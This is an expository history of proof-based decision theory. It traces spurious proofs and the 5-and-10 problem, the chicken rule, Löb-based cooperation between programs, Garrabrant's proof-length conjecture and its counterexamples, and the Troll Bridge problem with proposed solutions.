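Dai's rule for UDT depended on a "mathematical intuition" that nobody had specified. One candidate is formal proof, where the agent expects an action to have a consequence only if it can prove so from the world's source code and its own. Vladimir Slepnev emailed a design like this to the private decision theory list, reposted it as a LessWrong comment, and by August 2010 had expanded it into a post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010).

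### An agent that acts on proofs

The world is a program that runs the agent and returns a payoff. In the simplest example, the agent can take $5 or $10:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

Slepnev's agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if I do this, I get that much", then takes the action with the largest proved amount. The useful proofs in this problem are short because they need only the world's code.

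Several readers asked why the agent doesn't run the world program once with a 5 in place of `agent()` and once with a 10. That would work in this world, but a world program may also contain a second copy of the agent in slightly different code, such as its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that substitutes an action for one copy and misses the other will defect against itself. A proof can use the fact that the copies always agree, even if nobody has marked where they are. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a follow-up from September 2010, describes an agent that uses such proofs as controlling a program that has no inputs.

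The 2010 agent is safe in this world if its length limit is generous. Suppose it found a proof that taking $10 yields nothing. It would also find the obvious proof that taking $10 yields $10, and it goes by the larger figure. But Slepnev disliked the limit, because nothing in the world program determines how long it should be. A natural alternative is to stop at the first proof for each action. The following agent, a small variant of one in Benson-Tilsen (2014), *UDT with Known Search Order*, does this:

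```
def agent():
    for action in [5, 10]:
        for amount in [0, 5, 10]:
            if PA proves "agent() == action implies world() == amount":
                value[action] = amount
                break
    return the action with the higher value (5 if they tie)
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. No ordinary program can always tell whether PA proves a statement, so this agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any given program ever stops. (A program that searches for a proof stops only if there is one.)

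One would expect the agent to value $5 at 5 and $10 at 10, and to take the $10. It takes the $5.

### How a valid proof leads to $5

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for statements P that it also proves, even though everything PA proves is true.

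Now let A be the number the agent returns and U the amount the world pays. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one number.
2. □(A ≠ 10) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because an if-then statement follows from the denial of its first part.
3. □(A = 10 → U = 0) → value[10] = 0, because 0 is the first amount the agent tries.
4. value[5] ≥ 0, because the list has no lower amount.
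5. □(A = 5) → A = 5. If PA proves A = 5, then lines 1 to 3 give $10 a value of 0. By line 4, $5 does at least as well, and ties go to $5.
6. A = 5, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves A = 5. By lines 1 to 3, the agent then finds a proof that taking $10 yields nothing and takes the $5. If ties went to $10, the same argument would show that the agent takes the $10, for an equally bad reason.

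Each of these steps is valid. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The agent doesn't take $10, so "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" are both true. PA proves both, but the agent stopped at the first. A valid proof that exists only because the agent won't take the action is called spurious. The problem is using logic's if-then to represent what would happen if the agent took an action.

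The argument also requires PA to prove the order in which the agent searches. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the step in line 3 from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof before any other about $10" fails for an agent whose search order PA can't prove.

The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* gives two informal versions of the problem. In one, the agent supposes that it will take $5, recalls that it always takes the larger amount, and concludes that $5 must be larger. In the other, the agent is sure that it will never take $5. Anything follows from a falsehood, so it concludes that "if I take $5, I get a million" is true, and takes the $5. But this second version can't happen to an agent that relies on PA, because PA would have proved that the agent doesn't take $5 just before the agent took it. The repair deliberately uses this contradiction.

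### The chicken rule

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had already described something close to the problem. The comment considered an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, in a world that pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2. An "evil" source of probabilities could give 99% to "action 1 yields $1" and 99% to "action 2 yields $5". The agent would take action 2, and both statements would turn out to be true. The commenter didn't think this could happen to the proof-based agent. Slepnev later credited Benja Fallenstein, possibly because of this comment, with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

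Vladimir Nesov worked out a remedy on the mailing list in April 2011. Under his rule, an agent that proves it won't take some action must take that action immediately. Forum users call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". That December, Slepnev sent the list a thought experiment about an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule worked much better in that setting. Slepnev wrote up the result as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself.

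In the example, the rule adds three lines at the start of the agent's program:

```
    for action in [10, 5]:
        if PA proves "agent() != action":
            return action
```

Slepnev's proof that this works was for Newcomb's problem, but it carries over to the $5 and $10:

- From the world's code alone, PA proves A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10.
- Suppose PA also proved A = 10 → U = 0. The payoff can't be both 10 and 0, so PA would prove A ≠ 10.
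- The agent would then take the $10 under the new rule, and PA would have proved something false.
- PA proves nothing false, so it doesn't prove A = 10 → U = 0. The same argument rules out any wrong amount for $5.

The agent therefore values $5 at 5 and $10 at 10, and takes the $10. The rule is never triggered. Line 5 of the earlier derivation now fails because if PA proved A = 5, it would also prove A ≠ 10, and the agent would take the $10.

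Slepnev's first version of the post said that a spurious proof would make the formal system "inconsistent". A reader called Misha pointed out that the right word was "unsound", since the system would have proved something false without necessarily contradicting itself. Slepnev corrected the word and thanked Misha in the text. (A postscript to the same post mentions that Slepnev had just become a research associate of the institute now called MIRI, and didn't want to discredit it with stupid maths mistakes in public.)

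In March 2012, *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) described a rule for ordinary computers, for cases where the designer knows in advance how long the genuine proofs are. Eleven days later, Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) removed that requirement. Its agent searches until it has found a proof about each action, the longest of which has length L. It then checks every proof shorter than 10^L for one showing that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best proved result. A spurious proof and a genuine proof about the same action combine into a proof that the agent won't take it, so the check normally catches spurious proofs. It can miss one if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one.

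One reader finished Slepnev's post wondering "Why did I just read that?" Slepnev had not explained what spurious proofs are, because he had thought about them for so long that he found it hard to imagine anyone not seeing them as the main problem. He then added an explanation.

Many readers instead suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. Every action would then be possible, and the agent could compare conditional probabilities instead of if-then statements. Slepnev objected that a world may contain several copies of the agent. If each copy has its own source of randomness, the agent learns nothing about the others from its own random action, and it behaves much like a causal decision theorist. If they share one source, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out itself.

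### A bad proof on purpose

When Nesov proposed the chicken rule, nobody on the forum had published an example of a spurious proof misleading an agent. In March 2012 a user called orthonormal published the first part of a tutorial, *Decision Theories*. It warned that if a program's source code were public, opponents might cause the program to find spurious proofs that suited them. Nesov called this very speculative and asked orthonormal to rephrase it. Orthonormal agreed to mark it as speculation, but couldn't explain in detail how the trick would work. Slepnev then sent the mailing list a working construction, and Nesov returned to the thread to report it and acknowledge that orthonormal had been right.

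Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, published *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* on 25 March 2012. It describes an agent that takes advice from a separate proof searcher. If the searcher finds a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent works on the problem by itself. The world pays $5 for action 1 and $10 for any other action.

The searcher looks for a proof of only one statement, X: "taking action 1 yields $5, and not taking it yields at most $5". If PA proves X, the searcher finds the proof and the agent takes action 1. X is then true, since its second half is vacuously true when the agent takes action 1. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The searcher therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets $5.

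This searcher gives only valid proofs, so validity is not enough to make a source of mathematical advice safe. Nesov remarked that it differs from an ordinary searcher only in ignoring the natural proofs. The searcher is contrived, but Slepnev thought a designer could build a bad one by accident. If the world does a long calculation before it pays the $10, the genuine proof about the better action gets longer, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation. An agent that first considers actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one.

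Orthonormal asked whether a hostile world could mislead an agent whose searcher was honest and went through proofs in order of length. Over several days a user called gRR posted a series of attempts, and Slepnev found gaps in them. The last attempt was a world that searches for a proof that the agent takes action 1, with an eleven-step argument that the agent will take it. Slepnev eventually replied with a case where one of the steps doesn't hold, and gRR didn't answer. The step does fail as written, so the thread left the question open, although Orthonormal's tutorial cites the result as proved.

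### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In 2010, before the post about "could", Slepnev had described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that it and its opponent will make the same move. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and others developed this idea in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which each program can read the other's code. Their basic example, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

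Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for a proof about the other. Let P be "both cooperate". If PA proves P, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Therefore PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. They cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways, as long as each follows the FairBot rule. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because that would require PA to prove something false.

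FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better to defect. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can also prove, assuming that PA is consistent, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates. Later work showed that the cooperation doesn't need an oracle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

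These programs are easier to analyse than Slepnev's money-taking agent because they don't compare payoffs. Each looks for particular proofs and responds to them in a fixed way. In the comments on the 2010 post, readers tried to combine this method with general utility maximisation, but Slepnev doubted that this was possible. If a program maximised its own utility well in every game, its games against a copy of itself would give a unique fair solution to every bargaining problem, something game theorists had long failed to find.

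One reader wanted an algorithm that would treat its copies fairly and also do as well as possible against any opponent with a fixed move. The reply was a game in which two players each name a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they named, and otherwise both get nothing. The proposed algorithm would get $5 against a copy of itself, but against a program that always names 9, its best move is to name 1. So anyone facing the algorithm would rather enter the program that always names 9 than another copy. The reader wasn't convinced that giving in to such a program was wrong, but dropped the algorithm because of a different flaw.

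### Proof search in formal papers

The workshop note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) identifies which agents have the problem. An agent that only needs an action worth at least some amount, say $7, can act once it proves "if I take this action, I get at least $7". It then takes the action, so the "if" part is true and the proof can't be spurious. The problem arises when an agent needs to know about an action it won't take. Cautious agents that keep to a default unless they can prove another action is better are in this position. If the default is worth $10, such an agent might prove "if I take the default, I get $1" and take $5 instead, which makes the statement vacuously true.

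Benson-Tilsen showed in an August 2014 report that the order of the search can replace the chicken rule. Changing the list of amounts in the first agent above from [0, 5, 10] to [10, 5, 0] makes the agent try $10 first. If PA then proved that the agent won't take the $5, it would also prove that taking the $5 yields $10. The two actions would tie, the agent would take the $5, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen also proved that agents of this kind are guaranteed the best result, whatever the actions pay, if and only if their search starts with the best possible amount for every action.

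The report also lists objections to the chicken rule. An agent that follows it deliberately limits its knowledge of itself, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. It is also unclear how to adapt the rule to an agent that uses probabilities. If the agent is told to take any action it gives probability zero, it may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

Soares and Fallenstein used the best-first order in their paper on counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose first part is logically impossible. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the outcome it is considering. It needs no separate chicken rule. They also asked whether the same procedure could determine what another program ought to do. Suppose High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1, and a program always chooses Low.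 PA proves that the program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chose Med, it would get 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it reports Med as the program's best action. The example also appears in a forum post, *A different angle on UDT*. Slepnev had similarly warned in 2010 that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would "fail miserably".

The formal papers added exact conditions for success and failure but left out some of the history. Benson-Tilsen credits Slepnev with the model and Nesov with the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein cite Benson-Tilsen, but their reference list includes neither Slepnev nor Nesov.

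Putting the best outcome first doesn't make the agent reliable in worlds where the payoff depends on what PA can prove. Suppose action 2 always gives the second-best outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives the worst. PA proves only truths, so any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But to choose action 1, Soares and Fallenstein's agent must first prove "if I take action 1, PA doesn't prove that I won't". This is equivalent to "if PA proves that I won't take action 1, then I won't", and by Löb's theorem PA proves that only if it proves that the agent won't take action 1. If PA did prove that the agent won't take action 1, it would also prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take action 1, and PA would have proved something false. So the proof the agent needs doesn't exist, and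 it takes action 2. A problem called Troll Bridge shows that the explicit chicken rule has a similar weakness.

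## The proof-length conjecture and Troll Bridge

The chicken rule stops an agent from finding spurious proofs, but it doesn't explain what makes a proof spurious. A natural guess from the five-and-ten problem is that spurious proofs are longer, since the genuine proof about the $10 takes only a line or two and the spurious one has to go through Löb's theorem. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if one proof is much shorter than the other, the shorter one can always be trusted.

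### A conjecture left informal on purpose

Let φ and ψ be any two statements, and suppose the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, where ¬ψ means "not ψ". Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is then a "legitimate counterfactual consequence" of φ, meaning that ψ would be true if φ were. He did not offer this as a definition, because the test might miss some legitimate consequences.

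Most people at the workshop thought at first that the conjecture couldn't be right. After failing many times to find a counterexample, they started calling the conjecture "the Trolljecture".

When Garrabrant wrote up the conjecture for the forum, he explained why he had left three of its terms undefined. Defining "legitimate counterfactual consequence" would solve many of the field's open problems, so he gave examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who would never take both. He could have defined "much shorter" with a mathematical function, but if he had said only that a suitable function exists, no single pair of statements could have refuted the conjecture. He told readers to take "much shorter" to mean "half as long" for the time being.

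He also declined to say which proof system he meant. He wanted to exclude cases where φ → ¬ψ has no proof in PA but has a very short one in a stronger system, and where that short proof is why people reject ψ. This vagueness made the conjecture harder to refute, but his reading of "much shorter" made it easier to refute.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample and posted it as a comment the next day. Action 1 pays 5. Action 2 pays 10 if PA is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and 0 otherwise. The agent searches for proofs and follows the chicken rule. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that action 2 pays 10, and it takes action 1 and gets 5. But PA does prove that if the agent took action 2, it would get 0.

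Benja Fallenstein noticed a gap in one step of the argument, which needed PA to prove that, if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1. Fallenstein thought this required PA to be sound (to prove only truths), which is a stronger assumption than consistency. She also pointed out that her earlier example, described at the end of the previous section, would serve the same purpose. In that example, an action gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent won't take it.

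Eisenstat filled the gap in a reply. Suppose PA did prove that the agent avoids action 1. PA could then also prove that this proof exists. Since PA can read the chicken rule in the agent's code, it would conclude that the agent takes action 1, which is a contradiction. So consistency is enough. Eisenstat agreed that the original comment had jumped too far and turned it into a post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The post uses a simpler agent with no chicken rule, and action 1 is now the risky one:

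```
def world():
    if agent() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def agent():
    found = PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 10"
    return 1 if found else 2
```

The proof relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. As before, A is the agent's action and U is the payoff. The proof starts inside PA by supposing that A = 1 and U ≠ 0.

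1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded: □(A = 1 → U = 10).
3. PA can check that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent takes action 1: □(A = 1).
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves U = 10. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove A = 1 → U = 0.
5. If PA doesn't prove A = 1 → U = 0, then adding "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" to PA produces no contradiction.

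The theory "PA plus A = 1 and U ≠ 0" has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. So PA refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", which is the same as proving A = 1 → U = 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and it would take action 1 and get 0. PA can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency.

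So there is a proof that action 1 would yield 0 and no proof that it wouldn't. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. But PA is consistent, and a person looking at the code would expect action 1 to yield 10. Eisenstat allowed that someone might prefer to assign some probability to both 10 and 0. Even so, it is strange for a theory of counterfactuals to assign certainty to the less plausible answer.

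Eisenstat gave a second version to meet the objection that a proof's length can't fairly be compared with that of a proof that doesn't exist. In this version, the agent looks only at proofs up to some length *n*. The argument for A = 1 → U = 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. PA now proves A = 1 → U = 10 as well, because a proof can trace the agent's full run and show that it takes action 2, which makes the statement vacuously true. But this proof must be longer than *n*. If it were shorter, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would prove both that the agent gets 10 and that it gets 0. A large enough *n* therefore makes the proof of the wrong statement, A = 1 → U = 0, shorter than the proof of the right one by any chosen factor.

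Eisenstat traced the problem to line 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. The inference is valid, but people don't normally evaluate an action that way. Causal models have a standard method for avoiding it, but nobody had an equivalent for logic. To work out what would happen if a variable had a different value, the method cuts the links from the variable's causes, so that the change affects only what comes after it.

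One reader defended the conjecture by suggesting that the agent might consistently think that choosing action 2 of its own free will would make arithmetic inconsistent. The reader mostly didn't believe this, and Eisenstat had already found it odd that such a mechanism should arise in PA. The same disagreement came up again four years later.

### The revived conjecture

Garrabrant refused to name a proof system, so his conjecture could still be defended by choosing one stronger than PA. PA can't prove that action 1 yields 10, but with the added assumption that PA is consistent, the proof takes two lines. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* takes this approach, using a formula that came from a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop.

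Let S be a set of axioms and d(φ) the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ is

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

and one reads it as something like the probability that φ would be true if S were. If φ has a proof 100 steps long and the shortest proof of ¬φ takes 900, the value of φ is 0.9. When S is consistent, φ and ¬φ can't both have proofs, so the value of anything S settles is 1 or 0. The formula is meant for inconsistent axioms, which arise whenever someone supposes that a fixed program does something it doesn't do. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, but they prove some things sooner than others.

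In Eisenstat's example, let S be PA together with the assumptions that PA is consistent and that A = 1. U = 10 follows directly from the world's code and the two extra assumptions. A proof of U = 0 is longer because it must first establish Gödel's theorem to show that a consistent PA would have led the agent to take action 2. So U = 10 has a value near 1 and U = 0 a value near 0, as they should. The revived conjecture generalises this by strengthening PA repeatedly, each time adding the assumption that the previous theory is consistent. After enough rounds, the payoff with a high value is supposed to be the correct one. The proposal covers only programs built from questions about provability, and it is meant for an outsider reasoning about an agent, not for an agent that uses the formula to choose.

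Under the formula, values can be close to 0 or 1 if the shortest contradiction in S is long, but not if it is short. This is attractive because it fits the way a mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. The formula fits history less well, since mathematicians reasoned sensibly for years from axioms about sets before Russell found that they lead to a contradiction in a few lines. A commenter suggested measuring how long a particular reasoner would take to find each proof, instead of the length of the shortest proof.

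The values also don't behave like probabilities. The probability of rain should equal the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. The post sketches a case in which a statement has a value of about 0.67, while its two parts have values of about 0.55 and at least 0.25.

An update at the top of the post now concedes that this version of the conjecture fails too, and refers readers to another counterexample by Eisenstat. Take a statement X that is hard to settle, so that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some length L. For instance, X might be that some enormously distant digit of pi is even. There are two actions, *a* and *b*:

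- If the agent takes *a*, it gets 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.
- If the agent takes *b*, it gets 5.

The agent takes *a* only if it finds a PA proof shorter than L that *a* pays 10. Such a proof would settle X, so the agent doesn't find one and takes *b*.

Suppose that the agent had taken *a*, and that PA is sound. The agent's search must have found a proof that *a* yields 10, and since PA is sound, *a* does yield 10. This argument is very short and works whether X is true or false. A proof that *a* yields 0 would have to refute X, and there should be no short way to do that. The formula therefore gives a high value to "the agent would have got 10" even when the digit is odd and taking *a* would have yielded 0.

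Strictly, the counterexample is to a variant of the conjecture that assumes soundness instead of consistency. The difference doesn't matter if X is something a computer could check, like a digit of pi. If PA proved that the digit was even when it was actually odd, PA would also prove that it was odd, and so would be inconsistent.

One commenter wasn't persuaded, reasoning that if the agent took *a*, there must have been a short proof of X, so it is right to conclude that X would be true. The commenter then realized that this was the same backward reasoning that had made the original conjecture fail, and considered replacing the agent's code with *a* wherever it appears in the world and running the result. But that fails when the world also contains a different program that depends on the same mathematical facts, because working out what that program would do requires reasoning from the agent's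 action back to the mathematics and then forward again. The commenter therefore kept the conjecture as the best available candidate for "objective" counterfactuals.

Slepnev had rejected substitution in 2010 for a similar reason. A rule that bans all backward reasoning would also remove the link between an agent and its copies, because that link depends on the mathematics behind the agent's choice.

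### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's first example was hard to follow and to look up. In 2019 Demski retold it with a story that Demski thought had come from Benson-Tilsen. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to get across a river. Wading through the water is worth 0 and crossing the bridge safely is worth 10. But a troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which is worth −10 to the agent. In the first version, if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if PA is inconsistent.

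The agent looks for proofs of what each action would yield and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. If it has no such proof about crossing, it doesn't cross. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying off the bridge yields 0. Since it crossed anyway, it must also have found a proof that crossing yields 10, or at least 0.
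3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also follow the agent's search and prove that it does cross. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves C, C is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent finds the proof of C and stays off the bridge. (Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general and asked whether anyone could repair it. Taking the steps in the order above does so.)

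Demski objects here to the agent's certainty that crossing would have blown up the bridge, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

Stuart Armstrong objected that the argument fails if the agent's code makes it cross by default when it finds no proof. Demski answered that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. This seems to restore the result, though Demski hadn't checked the new proof in detail.

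### Agents that weigh risks

Andrew Sauer raised the more basic objection that an agent that is fairly confident, but not certain, of its own consistency should calculate that crossing has positive expected value, and so cross. Demski agreed that this seemed right, but later added a version of the problem to the post to show that such an agent still refuses to cross.

This agent uses probabilities and assigns probability 0 to anything that logic refutes. It follows a chicken rule: if its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and in a tie it doesn't cross. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

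Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever has a proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent refuses to cross.

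This argument does not depend on the sizes of the payoffs. If the payoff were −0.000001 for an explosion and still 10 for a safe crossing, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%. Demski's agent would refuse to cross, however confident it had been that its logic was consistent. In this case, the decision looks wrong as well as the reasoning.

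Sauer also objected that an agent with limited time might not have found the proof yet. Sauer argued that if "provable" means "provable by this agent", the agent's system can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski replied that "provable by this agent" was the right reading, and that the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length applies to this case, given some further assumptions.

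Another idea is to have the agent occasionally cross at random, so that it learns from experience that the bridge is safe. Demski argued that random exploration is another form of the chicken rule. An agent can take any action it assigns probability 0, any action it assigns a probability below some small threshold, or each action with a small fixed chance. All three rules make the agent take actions it has no good reason to take, so that it has sensible beliefs about them. A troll that punishes dumb reasons will also punish exploration, so the same argument applies.

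Demski extended this to logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, using a market where simple programs called traders bet on the statements. An agent using logical induction that faces the troll every day might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time. Then one day it would find the proof and never deliberately cross again. Demski left out the details of this case.

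Agents that learn only by trial and error, without logical reasoning, don't have the same problem. If the troll punishes their exploration, those that start out pessimistic about the bridge never learn to use it, but those that start out optimistic cross every time. A troll that allowed safe crossings only to agents that had already crossed safely would punish them all. Demski saw nothing wrong with an agent avoiding such a bridge, since it would get hurt every time it tried to cross.

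Designers who leave out the chicken rule expose their agents to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but agents with the rule fail at the bridge. Demski considered that the problem might be too hard to solve, and that people may have to accept agents with this weakness.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

A user called Gurkenglas thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was perfectly sane when restated. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge will therefore blow up, so the agent had better not cross.

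Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and so decides against the move. This is absurd, because one should work out what a move leads to before judging it a mistake.

Gurkenglas defended the chess player, arguing that someone whose skill varies from day to day should be more careful about what they will do next if they find themselves drawn to a move that usually appeals to bad players. Demski agreed, and conceded that the troll argument made sense if it was like this. Demski still had a narrower objection, that it is circular and unreasonable to expect bad play after a move if the only reason for thinking the move bad is that one expects bad play after it. Demski suggested concentrating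 on the agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. Demski could imagine coming to agree with Gurkenglas about the agent that relies on proofs.

Another commenter thought the agent's belief would be right for an outside observer. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent start across should expect an explosion, because only an inconsistent agent would cross. The agent itself, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and the argument matches Eisenstat's original diagnosis. This view leaves open how an agent could separate the effects of its choice from the other things its choice implies.

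Some defenders of proof-based decision theory deny that there is a mistake. They think the agent can reasonably believe that it controls whether PA is consistent, so the troll is punishing it unfairly. Demski called this the crux of the argument. Whether Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

One reader proposed that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replied that thinking more is usually a good idea, so the agent would need a way to tell when it isn't. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. Returning to earlier beliefs can also fail, for example if Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that this is happening. An agent that realises this and then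 erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and Omega still punishes it.

### Attempts to cross the bridge

*Passing Troll Bridge* describes an agent that gets across by being slower to believe proofs. In ordinary logical induction, once a statement has a proof, a trader can bet any amount on it without risk, so the market soon accepts it. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore stop the agent from deliberately crossing. The post limits how much each trader can bet at a time and adds a rich trader, the "enforcer", who bets whatever it takes to keep the expected value of crossing above 0.505. In this version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and an explosion 0. If a proof that crossing is bad appeared, the agent might disbelieve it and cross anyway. The step from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" then fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't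 produce the proof.

The argument depends on a result about gamblers that the post doesn't prove, and the post calls the solution "horribly hacky". Demski worried mainly that the solution seems unprincipled. An agent has good general reasons to believe proofs as soon as it sees them, and no general reason to make an exception here.

*Counterfactual Induction* returns to proof length and builds it into a variant of logical induction, so that an agent has definite beliefs about impossible worlds. Suppose A is a false assumption. The first idea is to compare how long it takes to derive a contradiction from A alone and from A together with a sentence φ. If adding φ makes the contradiction much easier to reach, φ gets a low value in the world where A is true. If adding φ doesn't help at all, it gets a value of 1.

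With this rule, φ and ¬φ can both get high values, and then nothing makes the market settle on a price. The post therefore adds conditions. For example, the values of φ and ¬φ must add up to 1, and the value of "φ or ψ" can't be more than the sum of the values of φ and ψ. The results still aren't probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has a value of about ½. There are four statements of the form "one of these three events happens". Their probabilities would have to add up to 3, but their values add up to about 2. If the market used these values as prices, a trader could buy all four statements and be sure of a profit of about 1.

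The post makes the proof-length idea precise, but it doesn't answer Eisenstat's objection that the shorter proof can lead to the wrong counterfactual. Its author also hadn't managed to show that all the conditions can always hold at the same time.

Demski set out a different approach in 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. It starts from Eisenstat's view that counterfactuals might work like probability theory, which tells people how their beliefs must fit together but not which beliefs to start with. If so, people should look for a few rules of coherence instead of a procedure for finding the one correct answer. One such rule is that if an agent believes "if I did B, A would happen" and then does B, A must happen. An agent can test such a belief by doing B.

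This kind of agent has a conditional expectation, which is what it would expect on learning that it crosses, and a counterfactual expectation, which is what it thinks would happen if it crossed. Suppose both are 10. If there were a proof that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, because it has to respect proofs, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because it thought crossing was a good idea, and the troll would leave it alone. A proof of disaster therefore would not make disaster true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Since there is no such proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case.

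The troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replied that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide as EDT does. EDT doesn't cross either, so no agent could get the 10, and the agent wouldn't be missing a better option.

A commenter tried to extend the proof to show that Demski's agent would fail as well. Demski found a step that assumed what it was meant to prove, and the commenter admitted the mistake. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent could keep a belief about crossing after proving it false. Demski accepted this as a drawback of the solution. The agent would have learned from crossing many similar bridges that they are safe, and would trust that experience over the proof.

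It is less clear how to make the two expectations agree in real situations. Demski's example is an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the big one. Suppose it believes, as CDT does, that its choice can't affect what is in the boxes. One day it takes only the big box, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It can't go back and take both boxes on that occasion, so it never discovers that it was wrong.

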